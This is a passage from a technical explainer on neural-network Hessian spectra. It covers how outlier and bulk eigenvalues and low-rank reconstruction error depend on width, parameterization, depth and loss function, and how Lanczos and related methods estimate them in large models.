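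The negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers, and their share of the spectrum stayed about the same. When Sagun and colleagues plotted them by percentile instead of position, the curves for different widths seemed to converge. That would mean the wider networks had a larger number of negative eigenvalues of about the same size, as in the last row of the table.

If the networks had one hidden layer, like the 7,960-parameter network of 2016, the widest had 55,660 parameters, about seven times as many as the narrowest. If the number of bulk eigenvalues also grew sevenfold and their sizes stayed the same, a small Frobenius error would grow by a factor of about √7 ≈ 2.6. The actual change is unknown because the plots don't show the sum of the squared bulk eigenvalues. By the sample-count bound, H_o has at most 10,000 non-zero eigenvalues here, so at larger widths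 any non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian beyond that number would have to come from H_f.

This is limited evidence for a general rule, because the experiments used tiny networks, one dataset, and one training recipe. The networks all shared the same step size, which is a particular concern because step size can directly influence the largest eigenvalue.

### Eigenvalue sizes depend on the parameterization

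Theory can cover much larger widths, but its results on eigenvalue size hold only for a given parameterization, which is the rule for how weights, outputs and step size scale with width. Three parameterizations are common. Let h be the hidden width.

- In the standard parameterization, a weight that enters a neuron with h inputs starts with a variance proportional to 1/h, which keeps the neuron's total input at a moderate size.
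- In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) parameterization, every weight starts with variance 1, and the network multiplies it by 1/√h when it computes the output.
- The mean-field parameterization, which many papers call μP, divides the final output by a further √h and multiplies the step size by h. This allows the hidden features to keep changing during training even when the network is very wide.

The standard and NTK parameterizations of a network can compute the same functions, but their Hessians differ. If a layer with h inputs has standard weights w and NTK weights u, with w = u/√h, the second derivative of the loss with respect to u is 1/h times the second derivative with respect to w. When every layer has h inputs, all the curvature along the weights shrinks by this factor, and the relative error of a rank-k approximation does not change. If the input layer keeps a fixed size as h grows,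 the curvature scales by different factors in different layers, and the relative error can change.

### Outliers that grow with the width

*Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018) derives how the spectrum scales in the standard parameterization. The paper studies the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly parameter changes alter a model's predictions and equals H_o for squared error. The networks have random weights, random Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of outputs, and their input dimension grows along with the hidden widths. As h increases, the average eigenvalue falls as 1/h, the average squared eigenvalue stays constant, and the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to h.

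These rates are compatible because p grows as h², while the trace, which is p times the average eigenvalue, grows only in proportion to h. H_o has no negative eigenvalues, so the number above any fixed threshold is at most the trace divided by that threshold. This means at most about h of the h² eigenvalues can be large.

The formulas also determine the reconstruction error, though Karakida and colleagues don't calculate it. Take a network with one output and N training examples. The non-zero eigenvalues of H_o are those of an N-by-N matrix, which contains the inner products of the examples' output gradients divided by N. In a wide network, the inner product of a gradient with itself is close to c₁h, and that of two different gradients is close to c₂h, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. As in the earlier symmetry example, equal diagonal entries and equal off-diagonal entries give one eigenvalue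 of

h(c₁ + (N − 1)c₂)/N

and N − 1 eigenvalues of h(c₁ − c₂)/N. All of them grow in proportion to h, so the relative error does not depend on the width. With N = 1,000, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, the eigenvalues at a width of 100 are one of 50 and 999 of 0.05. At a width of 10,000 they are 5,005 and 5. In both cases the top eigenvector leaves a Frobenius error of 3.2% and captures 50% of the trace.

The outlier exists because the gradients share a component, which c₂ measures. For activations symmetric about the origin, such as tanh, c₂ is zero if the network has no biases, and the outlier disappears at this order. Karakida and colleagues confirmed their formulas in simulations with tanh, ReLU and linear networks. A follow-up, *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019), notes that the whole spectrum has not yet been derived analytically, so the two-level description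 is reliable only when the number of examples stays fixed and the inputs have no more structure than independent Gaussian noise.

Outlier eigenvalues can also grow faster than the rest as a network widens. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, studied networks with d Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons, where h is at most d, trained to imitate a target network. The Hessian has dh eigenvalues. At several families of local minima with non-zero loss, most of them lie near zero. The number that do not is proportional to d, as is the number that grow linearly with h. If the near-zero eigenvalues do not also grow, the relative error of reconstructing the Hessian from the outliers alone falls with width.

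### A bulk that spreads out

Karakida's formulas leave out H_f, which behaves very differently from the other Hessian term as a network grows. *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2019) analyzes both terms in the NTK parameterization, with a fixed training set, smooth activations, and hidden widths that go to infinity one after another.

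For squared error, the non-zero eigenvalues of H_o converge to fixed values and stay constant during training. They equal the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (the matrix of inner products between output gradients) divided by N. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of H_f converges to a fixed value at initialisation, while the sums of all higher powers vanish. So the Frobenius norm of H_f stays finite while its spectral norm goes to zero, which requires a growing number of ever smaller eigenvalues. *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by another method, showing that the eigenvalues of the part of the Hessian not captured by the kernel scale as one over the square root of that part's dimension.

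Jacot and colleagues also prove that the product of H_o and H_f vanishes in the limit. Each matrix then acts on directions that the other sends to zero, and their squared norms add:

‖H‖² ≈ ‖H_o‖² + ‖H_f‖²

Suppose H_o has a single eigenvalue of 10, and the squared eigenvalues of H_f sum to 1. H_f might have 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 at a width of 100, and a million of 0.001 at a width of 10,000. The top eigenvector leaves a Frobenius error of 10% at either width, and no fixed number of further eigenvectors will reduce it noticeably in the wider network. The spectral-norm error falls from 0.1% to 0.01%.

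At initialisation, the top eigenvectors reconstruct the Hessian much less accurately in the mean-field parameterization. After allowing for the larger step size, H_o is unchanged and H_f is multiplied by √h. In the example, the squared eigenvalues of H_f sum to 100 at a width of 100 and to 10,000 at a width of 10,000, so the error with one eigenvector rises from 71% to 99.5%. For any fixed k, the error tends to 100% as the width grows. Jacot and colleagues derive this scaling for hidden layers of equal width, assuming their main theorem carries over, and have no corresponding result for training.

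In the NTK case, the error shrinks during training because H_f goes to zero with the residuals. The error at initialisation is therefore a poor predictor of the error at the end of training, especially for a network that fits its data closely.

In Arjevani's result on random initialisation, the averaged Hessian described earlier has an eigenvalue of at most 0.34/h that repeats at least (h − 1)² times. Since p grows as h², this bound shrinks as 1/√p, the borderline rate between a falling and a rising error. The squares of these eigenvalues sum to at most 0.12 at any width, but the bound on their contribution to the trace grows from 33 at a width of 100 to about 3,400 at a width of 10,000.

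However, the high-curvature directions differ between random draws, so averaging spreads the curvature over more directions. A trace of 33 could come from 9,801 eigenvalues of 0.0034, whose squares sum to 0.11, or from one eigenvalue of 33, whose square is about 1,100. The averaged Hessian therefore can't give the reconstruction error for an actual network.

Arjevani proves a bound on eigenvalue counts that holds for a single draw. For a network with ten inputs and a width of 1,000, which has 1,014,002 parameters, at least 94% of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 with 99% probability, and at most 15,000 are negative. But that interval is far too wide to give a useful bound on the sum of the bulk's squared eigenvalues.

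### Training at several widths

The largest Hessian eigenvalue after training depends heavily on the step size. When gradient descent with step size η moves along a direction of constant curvature λ, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the iteration diverges if λ exceeds 2/η. In many networks, the largest eigenvalue rises during training until it is close to this threshold and then stays near it, a state known as the edge of stability.

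In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and tracked the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. They multiplied the Hessian by a factor that compensates for the scaling of the step size. Under μP, the largest eigenvalue followed almost the same curve at every width and settled near 2/η, where η is the step size before scaling. Under the NTK parameterization it shrank as width grew, and under the standard parameterization its curve also varied with width. They reproduced some of these results in larger models, including GPT-2 and image networks trained on ImageNet.

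Another possible explanation for the similar largest eigenvalues in the 2017 experiment is that all four networks used the same step size η, so training drove each of them towards the same threshold, 2/η. Sagun and colleagues don't compare their eigenvalues with 2/η, so we can't tell how much of the match this explains. It would not explain why the other outliers also match.

Noci and colleagues plotted three of the top ten Hessian eigenvalues under μP. The lower ones differed more with width early in training and settled at lower values in the narrower networks. If the pattern continues down the spectrum, wider networks have a larger B for the same largest eigenvalue, and the error at k = 1 rises with width. This increase might level off quickly, since the curves for wide networks lie close together.

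There seem to be very few direct measurements of whether ten eigenvectors reconstruct a trained Hessian better or worse as the network grows, so the question remains open. None of the studies above reports the Frobenius error at a fixed k across a range of model sizes. Computing it requires the top k eigenvalues and the sum of all the squared eigenvalues for each network, but published comparisons usually give only the largest eigenvalues, sometimes with the trace. The trace cannot replace the sum of squares, as the example with a trace of 33 shows.

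### What extra layers do

Adding layers also adds parameters. Deng and colleagues study linear networks that learn from whitened data, with a target map that uses ρ input directions and ρ output directions, all with equal strength. In these networks, adding layers widens the gap between large and small eigenvalues without changing how many there are of each.

Each important eigenvector of H_o corresponds to a pair of one input direction and one output direction. The first layer receives the whole input, so it adds curvature to a pair as long as the later layers pass on the pair's output direction. The last layer can affect every output, so it adds curvature as long as the earlier layers pass on the pair's input direction. A middle layer requires both. All L layers therefore contribute equally to a pair if both its directions are in use, but only one layer contributes if one direction is in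 use, and none do if neither is.

One of their simulations has ten inputs, 16 outputs, three layers of weights, hidden layers of 20 neurons and ρ = 4. Its Hessian has 16 large eigenvalues, each about three times the size of the 72 small ones. Keeping only the large ones leaves a Frobenius error of 58%. Widening the hidden layers to 2,000 neurons would raise the parameter count from 920 to about four million, but in the theory neither the eigenvalue counts nor the error would change. Adding layers alone would bring the Hessian closer to low rank only slowly, with the error falling to 29% at seven layers and 1% at about 212.

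Deng and colleagues repeated the simulation with a tanh after each layer. The ratio still followed the number of layers, from two to seven, so the effect does not require a strictly linear network. It does depend on the equal strengths. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, give a formula for balanced linear networks in which the strengths differ (this Singh is not the author of the rank formulas). If σᵢ and σⱼ are singular values that the layers share, and c is the variance of the inputs in each direction, the corresponding eigenvalue is

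c (σᵢ²ᴸ − σⱼ²ᴸ) / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²)

or cLσ²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ if the two are equal. With c = 1, three layers and singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the non-zero eigenvalues are 3, 1.31, 1, 0.19 and 0.06. The two neat groups have become a spread, and a cut-off between large and small is a matter of choice. The paper's count of non-zero eigenvalues, at most the square of the smallest width, is too low when the input and output dimensions differ, but this doesn't affect the formula for their sizes.

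Real inputs also vary much more in some directions than in others. For such inputs, Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto can bound the largest eigenvalue only to within a factor of L. In their calculations, it was near the upper bound for images whitened to have equal variance in every direction, and near the lower bound for the original images. Most of the L-fold increase may therefore be absent on ordinary image data.

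Adding layers doesn't always increase the largest eigenvalue either. For a whitened dataset, their formula for a network at the least-squares solution is L·a^(1/L)·b^(1−1/L), where L is the number of layers, a is the variance of the inputs in each direction, and b measures the size of the part of the targets that the inputs can predict. With a = 100 and b = 0.2, the formula gives 8.9 for two layers, 3.4 for six and 3.7 for ten.

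In wide non-linear networks, depth can strengthen the outliers or remove them, depending on the activation function and the initial weights. Jacot and colleagues distinguish two regimes. In the ordered regime, the gradients of different examples become more alike with depth, and one eigenvalue per output comes to dominate H_o. In the chaotic regime, the gradients become orthogonal, and the non-zero eigenvalues gather around a single positive value. With one output and 1,000 examples, reconstructing H_o from ten eigenvectors would then leave a Frobenius error of 99.5%, however many parameters the network has.

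## Squared error, cross-entropy and other losses

Changing the loss usually preserves the basic shape of the Hessian spectrum. Arjevani notes that the 2016 experiments on two clusters produced a bulk of eigenvalues and a few outliers under both squared error and cross-entropy, and Singh and colleagues found very similar spectra under both losses in small networks. But the loss can change the number of outliers by one and strongly affects the size of the eigenvalues and how they change during training.

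### Where the loss enters

The loss affects H_o only through the K-by-K matrix A, and H_f only through the derivatives ∂ℓ/∂f_c. For squared error, A is the identity matrix and the derivatives are the residuals.

For cross-entropy, the softmax function turns the K output scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. As in Papyan's analysis, A is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of probabilities. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores are p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

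*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows that, for a change v in the scores, vᵀAv is the variance of the entries of v, weighted by the class probabilities. The curvature of H_o along a parameter change is therefore the average variance of the resulting score changes. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the same identity to study the curvature of classifiers. Under squared error, the curvature is the average squared length of the score changes instead.

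Raising all K scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. This direction has zero variance, so A has rank at most K − 1. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) points out that each training example has one such flat direction. With N examples, the rank of H_o is therefore at most N(K − 1), rather than NK.

The other eigenvalues of A depend on the predictions. With three classes, they are as follows.

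| Predicted probabilities | Eigenvalues of A |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.333, 0.333, 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.029, 0.010, 0 |
| 0.9998, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.0003, 0.0001, 0 |

Under squared error they are always 1, 1 and 1. *Fast Gauss-Newton for Multiclass Cross-Entropy* (2026) explains the shrinking values by separating the true class from its competitors. Let p_y be the probability of the true class and q the list of shares in which the other classes divide the rest. Then

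A = p_y(1 − p_y)(q − e_y)(q − e_y)ᵀ + (1 − p_y)(diag(q) − qqᵀ)

The first term is the curvature for the true class against all the others, and the second is the curvature for differences among the wrong classes. They give the values 0.029 and 0.010, respectively, in the third row of the table. Both terms contain the factor 1 − p_y, so they approach zero as the predicted probability of the true class, p_y, approaches 1.

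A depends on the predictions but not on the label, so an example that the network confidently gets wrong adds as little to A as one it confidently gets right. The error affects H_f instead, through the derivatives p − e_y, which are large for the wrong example.

### A few uncertain examples can carry the curvature

Suppose there are 1,000 examples in three classes, and the gradients of all 3,000 outputs are orthogonal and equally long. The non-zero eigenvalues of H_o are then proportional to those of the 1,000 matrices A. Under cross-entropy, if the network predicts uniform probabilities on ten examples and gives one class a probability of 99.98% on each of the other 990, the ten uncertain examples produce 20 large eigenvalues. Keeping those 20 leaves a Frobenius error of 0.7%. Under squared error, all 3,000 eigenvalues would be equal, and keeping 20 would leave an error of 99.7%.

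Cross-entropy can therefore make H_o nearly low-rank even when the gradients have no directions in common, but only if the predictions are very confident. If the 990 examples reach only 98% confidence, the error with 20 eigenvectors is 55%. In real networks the gradients also share class directions, so it is hard to tell how much of the concentration comes from the loss. The uncertain examples have large derivatives p − e_y, so they may dominate H_f as well.

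### What happens to the curvature late in training

Under squared error, the largest eigenvalues cannot shrink to zero if the network has K outputs, each with a bias. Raising one output bias by t raises that output by t for every example, so the curvature along each output bias is exactly 1. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, at least K eigenvalues of the Hessian are 1 or more, however well the network fits. *Flatland* (2026) similarly proves that the largest eigenvalue is at least 1/K when the squared error is averaged over the outputs.

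Under cross-entropy, the curvature along the output biases is the average of A, which shrinks as the predictions improve. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that the largest eigenvalue goes to zero as the predicted probabilities approach the labels, provided the network's derivatives stay bounded. They may not stay bounded, because softmax reaches a probability of 1 only with infinite scores, and the weights usually have to grow to produce them. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) suggests why the result can still hold. The Hessian behaves like a polynomial in the weights times an exponential, and the exponential falls faster than the polynomial grows.

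Experiments in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) show this drop in the largest eigenvalue at the end of training. The output gradients keep growing, but the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's outputs fall quickly. This happens because once the network classifies most examples correctly, gradient descent can raise their scores by scaling up the last layer.

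Smaller eigenvalues do not by themselves make the Hessian easier to reconstruct, because relative error does not depend on the Hessian's scale. Take the network f = ab with a = b and the loss log(1 + e^(−f)), which is two-class cross-entropy when the correct answer is class 1.

| Score f | Probability of class 1 | Eigenvalues of H | Frobenius error at k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.30, 0.12 | 37% |
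| 5 | 99.3% | 0.060, 0.0067 | 11% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00086, 0.000045 | 5.3% |

The largest eigenvalue falls by a factor of about 350, but the approximation error falls only by a factor of seven. With squared-error loss, where only H_f shrinks, the same network had an approximation error of 0.5% once its residual was 0.01. With cross-entropy, both terms shrink with the probability of the wrong class, and H_o eventually dominates only because the gradient of f grows. A nearly perfect fit is therefore weaker evidence of a good low-rank approximation under cross-entropy than under squared error.

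### Replacing K by K − 1

Only K − 1 of the K outputs are independent under cross-entropy, so Singh and colleagues replace K with K − 1 throughout their rank formulas. For the linear network with 64 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons, and 10 outputs, the predicted rank of H falls from 1,440 to 1,314. The rank of H_o falls from 640 to 576, and the bound for H_f falls from 900 to 819.

Having one fewer output removes 126 dimensions here. Twenty of them come from the output weights, since adding the same 20 numbers to every output's incoming weights changes all scores equally. The other 106 are lost because q, the narrowest width, falls from 10 to 9.

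The formulas carry over to cross-entropy even though A now differs from example to example. H_o has no negative eigenvalues, so a parameter change gives zero curvature only if it does so for every example. As long as every probability is positive, this means that the change moves all the scores of each example equally, so the rank doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. H_f has the same form as before, with p − e_y in place of the residual. The entries of p − e_y sum to zero, so Ω, the average product of p − e_y and the input, has rank at most K − 1.

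Singh and colleagues also tested the log-cosh loss, which sums log(cosh(f_c − y_c)) over the outputs. It behaves like squared error for small residuals and like absolute error for large ones. Its matrix A is diagonal with positive entries 1/cosh²(f_c − y_c), so K stays unchanged in the rank formulas. An output with a residual of 3 has a curvature of only about 0.01. The predicted ranks matched the measured ones exactly for all three losses.

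They repeated the reconstruction experiment under cross-entropy for the non-linear networks with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units. The cut-off was 1,314 eigenvectors, equal to 48% of the number of parameters instead of 53%, and they called the approximation excellent for ReLU, ELU and tanh.

Before training, the curves for H_o should be similar under squared error and cross-entropy. If the initial predictions are close to uniform, A is close to the squared-error matrix with one direction removed and the rest divided by K. Dividing by K doesn't change the relative error of H_o. However, the derivatives in H_f don't shrink by this factor, so H_f can make up a larger share of the full Hessian under cross-entropy.

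### K outliers or K − 1

The missing output should also remove an outlier, but the measured counts do not settle this. Wu and colleagues proved that a layer has K − 1 outliers at initialisation. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* gives K outliers for random networks under cross-entropy, and its simulation with ten classes has ten large eigenvalues. It also notes that the unequal eigenvalues of A can spread the spectrum more widely than under squared error.

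*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight clear outliers, from 828.6 down to 20.5, and a ninth eigenvalue near zero in a trained 50-layer image network with ten classes. The paper describes this as consistent with nine class directions, one of them too weak to stand out. But the estimates come from one ten-step run of an iterative method on 128 images. A run this short can miss or misplace the smaller eigenvalues, so the estimates can't show whether there are eight, nine or ten outliers.

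### Blocks in the matrix

The loss also affects where the Hessian's large entries lie. When weights are grouped by the neuron they feed into, the Hessian is near-block-diagonal if the blocks that link different neurons are small. In a 2004 report, *Large Scale Machine Learning*, Collobert found this pattern in a network with ten hidden neurons and two classes under cross-entropy, but not under squared error. Collobert's explanation was that training drives a factor in the cross-entropy Hessian towards zero. This factor is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class.

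Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, point out that the same factor also multiplies the diagonal blocks, so it can't explain why the off-diagonal blocks are smaller. They also found the pattern before any training, with both squared error and cross-entropy, in a network with eight hidden neurons and 100 outputs. They argue that the main cause is the number of classes.

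In a linear classifier with no hidden layer, each output has its own weights. Under squared error, each output also has its own term in the loss, so the Hessian blocks that link different outputs are exactly zero. Under cross-entropy, the block for two different classes i and j is the average of −pᵢpⱼxxᵀ, and the diagonal block for class i is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xxᵀ, where x is the input and pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i. If the predictions are uniform over K classes, the off-diagonal blocks are 1/(K − 1) times as large as the diagonal ones. They are equally large with two classes, but only about 1% as large with 100 classes.

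Under squared error, the off-diagonal block for two hidden neurons contains the product of their outgoing weights, summed over the K outputs. With random weights, positive and negative terms partly cancel, so this sum grows as √K, while the sum of squares in the diagonal block grows as K. Dong and colleagues prove that the ratio of off-diagonal to diagonal blocks falls as 1/√K under both losses, for random weights, Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of hidden neurons. Collobert's network had a single output, so under squared error the sum had only one term and no cancellation was possible. The theory doesn't explain why the pattern appeared under cross-entropy with only two classes.

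Dong and colleagues also varied the number of data clusters independently of the number of classes. With two classes there was no clear block structure however many clusters they used, but with 500 classes the structure always appeared in the blocks within each layer.

Off-diagonal blocks that are individually small can still add up, because a layer with m hidden neurons has m − 1 of them for every diagonal block. For squared error with K classes, the formulas imply that the hidden layer's off-diagonal blocks have about m/(4K) times the total squared norm of its diagonal blocks when examples far outnumber input dimensions. Dropping the off-diagonal blocks leaves a Frobenius error of 13% with eight neurons and 100 classes, but 98% with 1,000 neurons and ten classes. By this measure, the Hessian of a wide hidden layer in a ten-class network is far from block-diagonal.

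Blocks that link different layers behave differently. Under cross-entropy, Dong and colleagues saw periodic stripes in these blocks at initialisation, which faded as p − e_y shrank during training. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) describes the size of this component as proportional to how far the loss is from its optimum. But Dong and colleagues' formula for these blocks includes only the contribution from H_f, and H_o links layers too. For example, in the network f = ab with a perfect fit under squared error, the entry linking the two layers is as large as the diagonal entries.

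### Block-diagonal and low-rank are separate properties

A matrix's rank depends only on its eigenvalues, but its block structure also depends on the coordinates, so rotating the coordinates can destroy the blocks without changing any eigenvalue. Four 100-by-100 matrices, each divided into blocks of size ten, show the possible combinations of rank and block structure.

| Matrix | Error with top ten eigenvectors | Error with diagonal blocks only |
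|---|---|---|
| Ones in the diagonal blocks, zeros elsewhere | 0% | 0% |
| Identity | 95% | 0% |
| All ones | 0% | 95% |
| Random symmetric | about 83% | about 95% |

For a linear classifier under squared error, the Hessian has K identical diagonal blocks, one per class, each equal to the average of xxᵀ. If one input direction dominates, each block has one outlier eigenvalue, so the Hessian has K outliers. If all input directions are equally strong, the Hessian is still block-diagonal but has no outliers.

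Small off-diagonal blocks can also change the number of outliers. Suppose one input direction dominates in a ten-class problem, with strength 1, and the predictions are uniform. Under cross-entropy, the diagonal blocks alone would give ten outliers of 0.09. Each off-diagonal block is a ninth as large as a diagonal one, but including them all gives nine outliers of 0.1 and one eigenvalue of zero.

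### A bound that is tight for one outlier

For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and binary cross-entropy, Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, derive a limit on the largest eigenvalue without computing any eigenvalues:

λ₁ ≤ μ + σ√(n − 1)

Here n is the number of parameters, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues. Both can be computed from the traces of H and H², for which they give formulas in terms of the weights and the data.

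The bound is tighter when the curvature is concentrated in fewer eigenvalues. It is exact when one eigenvalue is positive and the rest are zero. With several equal outliers and a negligible bulk, it is too high by a factor of about the square root of the number of outliers. For the invented Hessian with ten outliers of 10, it is 31.6. Binary classification is the favourable case because K − 1 is 1, and the bound was close to the true value in tests on networks with 13 parameters.

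The formula for the trace of H² may be more useful than the bound, because it gives the sum of squared eigenvalues, which the published comparisons across widths don't include. However, the formula applies only to this type of network, and it sums over pairs of training examples, so the computation grows with the square of the dataset size.

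## Measuring the top eigenvectors and the error in large networks

For one type of small network, an exact formula gives the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For any network, products of the Hessian H with random vectors can estimate this sum, and Hessian-vector products also yield the top eigenvectors. None of these methods requires the p² entries of H. They are limited by rounding error, the memory needed to store the eigenvectors, and the amount of data used for each product.

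### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

A Hessian-vector product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. Software computes gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation in the program. To get Hv, the software computes the gradient ∇L, takes its inner product with v, and differentiates the resulting number with respect to the parameters, again by automatic differentiation.

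In the network f = ab with target 0, the loss is ½a²b² and its gradient is (ab², a²b). The inner product of the gradient with a fixed vector v = (v₁, v₂) is ab²v₁ + a²bv₂. Differentiating this with respect to a and b at a = b = 1 gives Hv = (v₁ + 2v₂, 2v₁ + v₂). H maps (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which matches the eigenvalues 3 and −1 found earlier.

*How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, ICLR Blogposts, 2024) reports timings of these products for two image networks and a language model. In the JAX software library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient, and in PyTorch it took four to five times as long for two of the three networks. Working backwards through the program twice, as above, uses more memory than carrying v forwards through the gradient calculation, because it stores the intermediate values of that whole calculation.

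The alternative is a finite difference, which compares the gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Granziol and Juarev use this version because it needs only two ordinary gradients, so it works for models whose parameters are spread over many processors. The step ε has to balance the error from higher derivatives, which scales as ε², against rounding error, which scales as 1/ε because the two gradients become nearly equal as ε shrinks. The best step in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.001 to 0.01 for a vector of length one, according to their formula.

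Smaller steps worked better in their tests on Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Outliers appeared for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

The lower limit may be due to rounding of the weights themselves, which the formula leaves out. A unit vector spread evenly over 160 million parameters has entries of about 0.00008, so a step of 0.00001 along it changes each weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, are 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so most of the changes would round to zero.

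### The Lanczos algorithm

Multiplying a random vector by H again and again turns it towards the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue. The Lanczos algorithm makes better use of the same products by keeping the information from every step:

1. Choose a random vector q₁ of length one.
2. At step j, compute Hqⱼ.
3. Record αⱼ = qⱼ·Hqⱼ, then subtract αⱼqⱼ and, after the first step, βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁ from Hqⱼ.
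4. Record the length βⱼ of what remains, and divide by it to get qⱼ₊₁.
5. After m steps, build an m-by-m matrix with the α values on the diagonal and the β values directly above and below it, and find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

The new vector is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, although step 3 subtracts the components along only two of them. Because H is symmetric, qᵢ·Hqⱼ equals Hqᵢ·qⱼ. This product is already zero when i is less than j − 1, because Hqᵢ is a combination of q₁ to qᵢ₊₁, which are all orthogonal to qⱼ.

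The eigenvalues of the small matrix, called Ritz values, approximate those of H. The most positive and most negative ones usually become accurate first. If y is an eigenvector of the small matrix, then z = y₁q₁ + … + yₘqₘ approximates an eigenvector of H. The algorithm also supplies an error bound, βₘ|yₘ|, and H has an eigenvalue within this distance of the corresponding Ritz value.

Computing the top Hessian eigenvectors of a small network takes little programming. *Recipe*, a short online guide, passes PyTorch's Hessian-vector product to SciPy's Lanczos solver, which returns the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues. The guide computes the loss on a chosen number of training batches, so these are the eigenvectors of the Hessian for that sample.

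In exact arithmetic, the algorithm finds only one eigenvector for each distinct eigenvalue when it starts from a single vector. The invented Hessian with ten eigenvalues of 10 and 9,990 of 0.01 has only two distinct eigenvalues, so the algorithm stops after two steps. It finds both values correctly but returns only one of the ten top eigenvectors.

Subspace iteration avoids this problem by multiplying a block of k vectors at once and making them orthogonal again after each round. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, used 128 rounds to extract one top eigenvector per class in image networks, including one with 28 million parameters. He then removed these directions and ran Lanczos on the rest, which showed the bulk more clearly.

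The method needs a gap between |λₖ| and |λₖ₊₁|, because each round multiplies the unwanted part by about |λₖ₊₁/λₖ|. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i, reducing that part a thousandfold takes about 73 rounds for k = 10 and about 6,900 for k = 1,000.

Papyan also applied these tools to H_o and H_f separately. The outliers came from H_o and most of the bulk from H_f. On CIFAR-10, H_o grew early in training and then shrank until it was negligible compared with H_f. This is direct evidence that, under cross-entropy, a close fit does not make H_f negligible.

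### Lost orthogonality and duplicate eigenvalues

In floating-point arithmetic, the Lanczos vectors gradually lose orthogonality. Rounding reintroduces a small component along an eigenvector that the algorithm has already found, and later matrix-vector products amplify it. The algorithm then finds that eigenvector again and reports a duplicate, or "ghost", eigenvalue. Ghosts are easy to mistake for the repeated eigenvalues expected from symmetry.

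The remedy is to subtract from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones, which requires storing them. The extra arithmetic can take little time. In an eight-step run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Granziol and Juarev found that everything apart from the Hessian-vector products added under 2% to the time. Memory is the larger problem. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) found that the algorithm lost accuracy after about 100 steps without this correction. They stored all the vectors for 1,200 steps on a language model with 168 million parameters, which took about 750 gigabytes across 16 processors.

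Papyan instead skipped the correction and kept only three vectors in memory. Duplicate eigenvalues, or ghosts, appeared, but the estimated spectra still matched the true ones in tests on artificial matrices. He was estimating the distribution of eigenvalues, which duplicates distort less than they distort a list of eigenvectors.

### A density instead of eigenvectors

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates how many eigenvalues lie in each range. It starts from a random unit vector, which has, on average, 1/p of its squared length along each eigenvector. The squared first entry of each eigenvector of the small matrix gives the weight of the corresponding Ritz value, and the weights add up to one. Multiplying a weight by p estimates the number of eigenvalues that the Ritz value represents. *WinQ* (2026), a paper on training language models with low-precision weights, describes the usual final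 steps of averaging over several random vectors and smoothing the result into a curve.

In the invented example, the Ritz value 10 has an average weight of 0.001, which corresponds to the correct count of ten outliers. But the weight depends on how much of the starting vector lies in those ten directions, so the estimated count from one starting vector has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The method is more precise for the bulk, where each weight averages over many eigenvalues.

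Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m steps of the method resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest, so 1,200 steps can resolve eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. Their error bands were wider for H than for H_o. They attribute this to H's negative eigenvalues, which make the algorithm work inwards from both ends of the spectrum and roughly halve its effective depth.

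### Estimating the reconstruction error

Let v be a random probe whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of vvᵀ is then the identity matrix, so the average of ‖Hv‖² = vᵀH²v is the trace of H². This trace is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the squared Frobenius norm of H. Fernandez and colleagues note that each diagonal entry of H² is the squared length of one column of H, which takes one product with H to compute. Computing the trace exactly therefore takes p products, one per column, while random probes estimate it from a few.

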